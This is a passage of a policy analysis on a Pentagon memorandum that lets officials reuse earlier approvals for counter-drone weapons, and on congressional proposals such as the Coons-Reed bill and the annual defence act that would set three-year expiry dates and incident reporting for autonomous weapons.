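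Officials must also use approvals, test results and safety measures that another service or federal agency has already accepted. They must issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues if tests indicate a low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). A task force called JIATF-401 coordinates the work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments.

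The memorandum speeds up weapons safety and legal reviews, which are separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons. But many anti-drone weapons don't need senior review, because they defend bases under an operator's supervision or only jam a drone's signals. For those weapons, the safety and legal reviews are among the most important remaining checks.

There is a good case for skipping repeat reviews. If the Army has thoroughly reviewed a jammer, the Navy learns little by reviewing the same jammer with the same software for the same job, and a base goes without protection while it waits. Repeat reviews also take up the time of scarce reviewers, who would do more good examining weapons that are actually new. A shared store of hazard assessments might also make gradual change easier to see, since an engineer at one base could compare its version of a system with those used elsewhere.

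The rule also allows approvals to be reused only in some cases. A jammer moved from a desert range to a base beside an airport has a different use, or at least different surroundings, so a careful official could insist on a new review.

Critics of such reuse can point to the incentives. An official who refuses a request must send the task force a signed explanation, and one who takes longer than 30 days can expect the requester to notify Hegseth's office. The release mentions no comparable requirement for deciding that a change was not material. Someone who is unsure whether an update matters will therefore find it easier to decide that it doesn't, and will face the same choice at the next update.

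Suppose the Army approves an automatic gun to protect a remote depot from small drones. The Air Force reuses the approval for a similar base, and then for one with more air traffic. A software update extends the gun's range, and another adds larger drones to its targets. At each step the official sees a recent approval for something very similar. The original reviewers never considered a light aircraft with a broken radio, because hardly any light aircraft flew near the depot. At the last base, light aircraft pass every day.

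Both readings are right in some cases, because reuse removes waste when the system and its surroundings are the same but hides risk when they are only similar. Which case is more common depends on how officials apply the word "material", and the memorandum is too recent for there to be any evidence on this.

A later correction to the guidance changed who receives the legal reviews. Under the first version, the services were to send completed reviews to a deputy general counsel for uncrewed systems, who would also help to coordinate a review before fielding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a copy dated 5 November drops the line about the fielding review and sends the legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which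 may be only administrative, but the reviews now pass through a task force that also works to remove delays in approvals.

### An expiry date for approvals

Congress may write the directive's review process into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act, finished on 10 June, includes a section on autonomous weapons that would do this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would show whether a weapon's behaviour had changed after a series of small updates, even if no single update had looked important.

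The committee's text largely follows a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* contains the most direct answer to gradual change, a three-year limit on each approval. Officials would then have to review a weapon already in service as if the armed forces had never deployed it. The patrol area that grew by 2% a month would come up for review by the time it had doubled.

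The bill could also let gradual change escape review, because it would treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too. If officials verify version A, version B might be similar enough to count, and version C might resemble B but not A. Read strictly, the bill doesn't cover C, because the original must be a weapon that officials themselves verified. A hurried programme office might read it more loosely and compare each version only with the one before. Adding a sentence that requires every variant to be compared with the version officials examined would remove the ambiguity.

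The Coons-Reed bill would also keep the exemptions for unarmed platforms and for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, so the invented vessel's first and third upgrades would still be exempt. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human monitors continuously, after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. As drafted, the exempted weapon would no longer need a new review every three years. That is odd, because people are most likely to miss gradual changes in a weapon that nobody watches continuously.

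It is uncertain whether any of this will become law. On 14 July, a motion to begin Senate debate on the committee's bill failed with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. Eight days later, the House passed its own version, which includes a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House bill would also require rules for software that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such rules would apply to systems such as Maven, which the directive may not cover because it focuses on weapons.

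On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a year-end package that may include the defence act. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating, partly over money for the war with Iran, and that Thune hoped to release a text that weekend. If the act fails, the provisions will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Coons and Reed could then reintroduce them in the next Congress, which their party will control.
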